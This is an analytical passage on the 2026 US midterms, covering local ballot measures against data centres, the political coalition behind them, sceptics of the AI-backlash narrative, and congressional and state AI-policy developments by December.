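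Citizens rather than officials started more than half of the November measures, and 77 per cent of all the votes went against data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). These results are easier to interpret than the congressional ones because the measures had no candidates or party labels.

The ballot measures on data centers were less drastic than some headlines implied. Despite its title, The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* lists at least six places that voted for an outright ban. Many of the other measures cap a site's electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, or last for a limited period such as 180 days. A much stricter measure in Kansas imposes a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

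The measures united people who rarely vote together. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, heard about utility bills and data centres at almost every door, and he regards putting data centres in Black communities as environmental injustice. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, a report for Fox Business, emphasises electricity costs, land use and local control, concerns that conservatives can raise without mentioning justice. Left-wing and conservative populists did not have to settle these differences, because they could vote against a data centre for different reasons. The alliance against the federal ban on state AI laws had held together in a similar way.

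The coalition's aims overlap only slightly with controls on frontier models. A 25-megawatt cap applies equally to a site that streams films and one that trains a frontier model, and a developer that builds in the next county can train the same model there without additional testing. People who want AI to slow down might still welcome the caps, since enough of them would make computing power scarce, but there is little sign of that yet. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reports that more than 300 local bans have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while 38 gigawatts should come online by 2027. The National Law Review, writing for developers and investors, expects the new limits to make existing sites more valuable, so the companies that built first may gain from a vote against data centres.

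A safety campaign that relied on this coalition could also lose it quickly. If technology companies paid for their own power plants and household bills stopped rising, many opponents would be satisfied even if no AI model had been audited. Anthropic, which pays for much of the safety camp's political work, needs large data centres itself. Public First has also sided against the left. In North Carolina, for example, it spent more than $1.6 million to help Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a progressive challenger.

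Opponents of data centres and the safety groups both distrust the companies, and some politicians used that distrust to link the two issues. In his victory speech, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia described technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning that their own products could cause human extinction. This message could appeal both to people worried about extinction and to people who simply disliked billionaires.

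### The sceptics

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats win. Two organisations that favour light regulation think such claims are overstated.

The Cato Institute notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that AI was a low priority for most voters. The Ohio point is fair but limited, because places outside Ohio voted almost unanimously the same way. A stronger objection, which Cato does not make, is that towns tend to hold such votes where a developer has proposed a project and neighbours have organised against it. In a Heatmap poll in August, however, 75 per cent of the public opposed data centres in their own communities, which partly answers that objection. Cato thinks local communities should make these decisions, even when they refuse, so it is not simply taking the developers' side.

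Adam Kovacevich of Chamber of Progress, a left-of-centre technology trade group, argues that Democrats did not win by running against technology. The Blaze (2026) reports his two findings, that Democratic candidates for governor who did not support data-centre bans did better than those who did, and that almost all the Democrats he considers "pro-innovation" won. The second finding is weak evidence because most kinds of Democrat did well in 2026 and Kovacevich himself decided who counted as "pro-innovation". The first is more interesting, but the candidates who supported bans may have been running in states that were harder for Democrats to win.

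Wins by Democrats who campaigned on data centres are also weak evidence that the issue decided races. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler describe several such wins in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, including that of Sherrod Brown, who returned to the Senate two years after Fairshake spent $40 million to remove him. In such a good year for Democrats, Brown might well have won whatever he had said about data centres. Kovacevich is probably right that AI did not decide who controls Congress. It may have mattered in a few close races, but there isn't enough evidence to identify them.

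Politicians can react before this is settled. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, expects members of Congress to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's money. If enough of them feel that way, Leading the Future inspires much less of the fear that made Fairshake effective, even if its advertisements worked.

### What had changed by December

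The new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House is the most openly bipartisan result. According to Lau and colleagues, its chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, and its members plan to help write AI bills. A caucus cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, so it will depend on the committees.

The committees were already arguing about who should handle AI. In October Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker in January, declined to rule out a special panel on AI. By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee on AI, but on 1 December Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over him. Schumer had not given his view. A special panel could gather expertise that is now scattered, but it might spend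 two years holding hearings while the existing committees kept control of the bills.

Democrats have promised extensive oversight. They plan to examine AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, Nvidia, the administration's decisions on chip exports, and federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance. Senator Ed Markey joked that somebody would have to "plant new forests" to print all the subpoenas. Oversight is the promise the party is most likely to keep because, unlike a new law, it needs neither Republican votes nor Trump's signature. Hearings can reveal what companies knew about a dangerous model, but they can't force anyone to fix it.

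The states may act sooner. Democrats flipped six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Bills like SB 53 could now pass in more states, but Newsom and Hochul showed that a Democratic governor may still insist on a weaker version.

Some Republicans have begun to question their party's message. Greta Joynes, a Republican technology lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that "beat China" had failed to resonate "in places that it really needed to". Another strategist said Republicans had done a bad job of explaining how their policies would help ordinary people. Both complaints are about persuasion, so the party could address them by changing its slogans without changing its policy. Leading the Future says it will return in 2028.
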